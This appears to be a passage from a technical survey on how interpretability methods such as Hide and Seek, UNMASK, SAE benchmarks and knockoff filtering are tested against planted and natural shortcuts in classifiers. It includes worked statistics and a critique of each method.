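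Yoshida and colleagues added an equal number of pictures without shape A and labelled them "not present". A red patch could then come from a picture labelled "red" or one labelled "not present", so its colour alone no longer determined the answer. They report that this solved the problem.

The extra class does not rule out every version of the shortcut. A probe might combine the patch's colour with a separate sign that shape A is somewhere in the picture. Because shape A stayed in the same place throughout each test set, this probe would still predict the right colour there. A stricter test would keep shape A in every picture but swap its position with another shape's, then check whether the probe's prediction at each patch changes to match.

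## How are these methods tested against known shortcuts?

Researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, train models that rely on it to different degrees, and check whether a method's score rises with that reliance. A method that passes can confirm a shortcut someone has already named but may still fail to find one nobody has thought of. Other tests use well-known natural shortcuts or check whether a feature set can represent a shortcut.

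### Planting a shortcut

Researchers choose a cue, such as a patch in a different colour for each class. They train several models, adding the cue to a different share of the training images for each, from 0% to 100%. They measure how much each model relies on the cue by testing it on images that carry the wrong class's colour. They then apply the method being tested to every model and compare its scores with the measured reliance.

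The table shows invented results for two methods.

| Training images with the patch | Conflicting examples classified by the patch | Score, method A | Score, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 98% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 97% | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Both scores rise with reliance on the patch, with correlations of 1.00 for method A and 0.96 for method B. But method B gives a score of 0.45 to the clean model, which was trained without the patch. Despite the high correlation, someone using method B would suspect that this model relies on the patch when it doesn't.

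The comparison should use the network's measured reliance on the patch instead of the share of images with the patch, because that share describes only the data. Sagawa and colleagues trained several networks on the same Waterbirds images, and the networks differed widely in worst-group accuracy. A method that examined only the training data could not tell those networks apart.

A method may also pick up correlations in the audit set instead of what the model has learned. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tests for this with images in which two features predict the label. One feature correlates positively with the label in both the training data and the audit set. The other has a correlation of −0.8 in the training data but a positive one in the audit set. A method that measures what the model learned should give the second feature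 negative importance, while a method that only measures correlations in the audit set will give it positive importance.

To test ICON, Rane and colleagues added a microscope artifact to skin-lesion photographs and varied the rate in this way. Other experiments use a single high rate. In two of the datasets in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), the shortcut agrees with the label in 98% of the training images and conflicts with it in the other 2%. The test set has 1,000 images, balanced so that following the shortcut does not raise accuracy.

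### Confirming a shortcut or discovering one

A researcher who already suspects a specific shortcut can confirm it by checking one score, but discovering a shortcut requires the method to rank it above thousands of other candidates and a person to recognise it as a shortcut.

A method that can confirm a suspected shortcut won't necessarily be good at finding unknown ones. Suppose it detects 90% of real shortcuts and raises a false alarm for 5% of irrelevant features. A positive result is useful evidence if the researcher is testing one well-founded suspicion. But if the researcher tests 10,000 candidates and only one is a shortcut, the same error rates will produce about 500 false alarms, and the method may still miss the shortcut.

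*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of explanation on models trained to rely on planted shortcuts: maps of the important parts of an input, scores for concepts, and rankings of influential training examples. They were ineffective at detecting a shortcut the user did not know in advance, especially one that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The maps also sometimes indicated a shortcut in models that did not rely on one.

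*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations of models with and without the shortcut. An experimenter can train both models, but someone auditing a deployed model rarely has a version without the shortcut to compare it with.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) combine two of these kinds of explanation by highlighting the regions of training images that most influenced a prediction. They report that this revealed patch shortcuts that ordinary maps missed. The user doesn't have to name the patch beforehand but still has to recognise it in the highlighted regions, which is easier for a patch than for a blur that covers the whole background.

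### Hide and Seek

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model relies on a concept by hiding that concept in images. To test whether a classifier uses smiles to recognise men, the method selects the 50 photographs that best match a description of a smiling person, according to a model that compares images with text. The method then hides the region of each photograph that best matches the concept, such as the mouth, and records how much the classifier's probability for "male" drops. The concept's score is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, so a concept scores lower if its effect varies widely between photographs.

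The researchers first compared these scores with a reference that also hid concepts, but used separately drawn outlines. They acknowledge that this similarity could favour their method, so they added a test with a planted shortcut. They placed a solid block of colour in a fixed position, with one colour per class, and varied the share of training images containing it from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained a classifier at each of the 11 rates, both on celebrity photographs (CelebA) and on photographs of everyday scenes (COCO-Stuff).

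They measured reliance on the block as

gap = accuracy without the block − accuracy with the block

and calculated its correlation with the average absolute score of 26 ordinary concepts for the celebrities and 103 for the scenes. The gap becomes more negative as the classifier benefits more from the block, while the ordinary concepts should matter less. A good method should therefore have a positive correlation. The table also includes TCAV, which measures how the output responds when the activations move in a concept's direction, and three versions of the post-hoc concept bottleneck model from the first section.

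| Method | Correlation, celebrities | Correlation, scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Concept bottleneck, ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| Concept bottleneck, CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| Concept bottleneck, SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

(One sentence in the paper mentions four rates, but the reported p-values fit 11.)

None of the concept bottleneck models tracked the classifier's reliance on the shortcut in both datasets. Their readouts imitate the classifier's predictions, and the readout weights serve as importance scores for the concepts. On the celebrity photographs, the ResNet-18 version's weights rose sharply when the rate reached 100%. The classifier's accuracy without the block had collapsed by then, so the large weights indicated that the readout was no longer imitating the classifier well.

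The test did not require Hide and Seek to find or even score the block. The correlations show that the scores of ordinary concepts fell as the classifier came to depend on something else. These scores might also fall if the classifier were badly trained. A user would learn that the model relied less on smiles or hair, but not what it used instead.

The gap also measures the classifier's reliance on the block imperfectly, because it depends on how often the block appears. The researchers calculated the accuracy with the block on images that carried it at the same rate as in training. If the block raises accuracy by 20 percentage points on the images that have it, the gap is −2 points at a rate of 10% and −20 points at 100%. Giving test images the colour of the wrong class would have separated reliance from frequency.

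### UNMASK: screening a cue and then removing it

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test a text classifier against natural shortcuts that earlier research had already documented. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
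3. A screening test checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. Another language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and the researchers measure how the classifier's prediction changes.

The screening test needs only existing examples. For instance, suppose that negation words are associated with the label "contradiction". The researcher takes the examples that are not contradictions and compares those with a negation word to those without one. In an invented case, the classifier wrongly predicts "contradiction" for 60 of 200 examples with the cue and 80 of 800 without it. The two rates are p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.10, and the rate over all 1,000 examples is p = 0.14. The test statistic is

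z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

which gives 0.20/0.0274, or about 7.3. A value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, so this cue would pass easily.

A small effect can still produce a large z. Rates of 11% on 20,000 examples and 10% on 80,000, for instance, would give a z of about 4.2. Examples with negation may also be harder for other reasons, so the fourth step is necessary. The screening can also miss a shortcut because it compares errors on training examples, and a network that has memorised those examples makes none, like the ResNet50 that classified every Waterbirds training image correctly.

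Ravuru and Srivastava tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training them on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The first step produced 625 candidate patterns, and ten remained after the statistical tests. All ten passed the screening on both models. Removing the patterns then confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of these patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The third-to-last column gives the average change in that label's probability after the edit, presumably for BERT.

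| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change (points) | Confirmed, BERT | Confirmed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
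| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio was not confirmed as a shortcut for either model, which the researchers cite as evidence that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model relies on it. But the pattern's average change was larger than that of two patterns they confirmed for BERT, and it occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to establish an effect. The three patterns confirmed only for BERT are better evidence, because their effects on RoBERTa were below 3 percentage points and not significant.

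The edits can also cause errors. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. If the other six changed the label and the classifier's probability fell by 100 points each time, the average would drop by 6 points even for a classifier that didn't rely on the pattern. This is an extreme case, but 6 points is twice the minimum effect the researchers required and close to the smallest effects they confirmed.

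On sentiment classification, the method confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. The researchers expected this because the patterns were lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent", which express the sentiment that the task measures. But an edit that preserves the sentiment can replace "terrible" with "dreadful". If the prediction then changes little, the classifier doesn't need those particular words, but it may still rely on sentiment words.

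On online comments, the method confirmed all ten patterns for both models, including mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation. Insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, although they are legitimate evidence of a toxic comment. The method usually removed several patterns from a text at once, so the measured effect can't be attributed to any one pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to form groups for last-layer retraining. BERT's worst-group accuracy on the comments rose from 59.0% to 71.8% without labels for the demographic groups mentioned in them, similar to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with hand-labelled groups. On HANS, a natural language inference test designed to expose reliance on shared words, a different retraining method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points.

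Rediscovering MNLI's known shortcuts is only moderate evidence that the method could find unknown ones. Researchers have written about these shortcuts for years, so the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on descriptions of them. The method also cannot find a shortcut that no short program can express, such as one based on topic or writing style.

### Testing the feature set

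A search through SAE latents can reveal a shortcut only if the SAE represents it well. Nobody knows the full list of features in a real language model, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from a known list. Each of the 16,384 features has its own direction in a 768-dimensional space, so the directions overlap. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a broader feature is present, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Every activation is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant, the structure SAEs are designed to recover.

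The researchers trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each, matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction, and measured how well the latent detected that feature. The best kind had an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the same activations, averaged 0.974 over the 4,096 most frequent features. The labels gave the probes an advantage, but the comparison shows that the activations contained the information needed to detect these features and that the SAEs lost some of it.

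The score of 0.88 also leaves out features that no latent matched. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, at least 12,288 features have no matching latent of their own. A rare shortcut could be among them, which would make it hard to find by reading the latents.

As the researchers strengthened the correlations between features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations better but detected individual features slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to SAEs mixing correlated features in one latent. This matters for finding shortcuts because a shortcut is correlated with the intended feature in the training data. If one latent represents both waterbirds and water, removing it to get rid of the water shortcut also damages the waterbird feature.

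*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* tests this situation more directly with artificial activations. Its dataset contains 1,000 overlapping concepts. In one version, a concept that determines the class is correlated with one that does not. The researchers know the direction of both, so they can check which one a method ranks higher.

*SAEBench* (2025) tests SAEs on real language models instead. One of its measures, the spurious correlation removal score, automates the SHIFT procedure from the section on erasure, removing the latents most associated with the shortcut from a classifier trained on biased data. The score is

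(A_removed − A_biased) / (A_clean − A_biased)

where the three accuracies are those of the classifier after the removal, before the removal, and with training on the intended feature alone. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the removal did as well as clean training. With the accuracies from the SHIFT experiment, which were 88.5%, 61.9% and 93.0%, the score would be 0.86.

The score depends on how many latents the researcher removes. In one set of results in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the score rose from 0.09 with two latents removed to 0.53 with 100, then fell to 0.34 with 500. Removing too many latents probably also removes information about the intended feature.

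The automated version of SHIFT replaces the human judge with a probe trained to predict the shortcut, so it tests whether a known shortcut can be confirmed. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), an earlier paper on the score, used a language model to filter out latents the model could not interpret. Scores with and without the filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter changed the comparison between SAEs only moderately. This correlation does not show that a person would have recognised the shortcut without being told about it.

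The score also uses only two datasets, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). One contains biographies like those in the SHIFT experiment, where deleting gendered words worked without an SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that SAEBench's measures vary substantially between runs, which makes small differences between SAEs hard to interpret.

### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

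When a researcher searches thousands of latents, some will seem to predict the label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) limits these false discoveries with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the real latents, but Enkhbayar generates them without using the labels, so they contain no information about the label that the real latents lack.

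The next step is to fit one logistic regression to the latents and knockoffs together, with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights. Each latent j gets the statistic

Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its knockoff|

For a latent with a weight of 0.40 and a knockoff with a weight of 0.05, W is 0.35. If a latent adds no information about the label beyond the other latents, the readout has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many useless latents have large positive ones. The method selects the latents with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

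(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the target rate of false discoveries.

Enkhbayar applied this method to Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentiment-labelled sentences from film reviews. The test covered the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents. With q = 0.10, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or less, because 12/129 is 0.093 and 13/129 is just above 0.10.

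The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these particular 129 latents could be false discoveries. The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to match the distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but SAE latents are usually zero, so the limit is only approximate here.

A "false discovery" in this method is a latent that adds no information about the label to the readout. A latent for a real shortcut predicts the label, so it counts as a true discovery. Knockoffs can shorten the list of latents a person has to read, but the person still has to decide which ones are irrelevant to the task.

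Enkhbayar suggests that latents with strongly negative W may represent spurious relationships. The method doesn't support this, because useless latents produce negative values by chance. The paper also implies that the unselected 75% of latents are noise, but a latent may go unselected because it shares its information with others or because its effect is too weak to detect with this many sentences.

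### How planted shortcuts differ from natural ones

A method that misses a planted block of bright colour probably won't do better with a subtle natural shortcut. Finding a planted shortcut is less informative, because planted shortcuts are often much simpler than natural ones. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a dataset in which the word "spielberg" is added to the start of every positive film review in the training data and "jonah" to the start of every negative one. A word count would reveal this immediately. By contrast, the house style in Verma's fake-news audit was spread over too many words to delete.

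Many planted shortcuts also occupy a small, fixed part of the input, which suits methods that hide or highlight regions. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that Hide and Seek cannot measure concepts such as lighting, which have no region to hide, and a test with a coloured block planted as a shortcut could not expose this weakness.

Experimenters also know exactly which examples contain a planted shortcut, but labels for natural concepts may be wrong. Tokas and colleagues discarded 27 of the 170 concepts in a standard image collection, including "clock" and "eye", after finding that their labels were unreliable. A concept method that works with perfect labels for a planted patch may therefore do worse on natural concepts.

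Even a documented natural shortcut may be too weak to test a method. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* uses photographs of fireboats and lifeboats, where jets of water are a known shortcut. A probe trained on the original photographs was 99.6% to 100% accurate on held-out ones, which left nothing to repair, so the researchers strengthened the shortcut. The images in their altered dataset are realistic, but they chose how strong to make the shortcut. Leaving out a whole dataset, as Fomin did, avoids such changes, but the right shortcut is not known in advance, so this test cannot show whether a method has found it.
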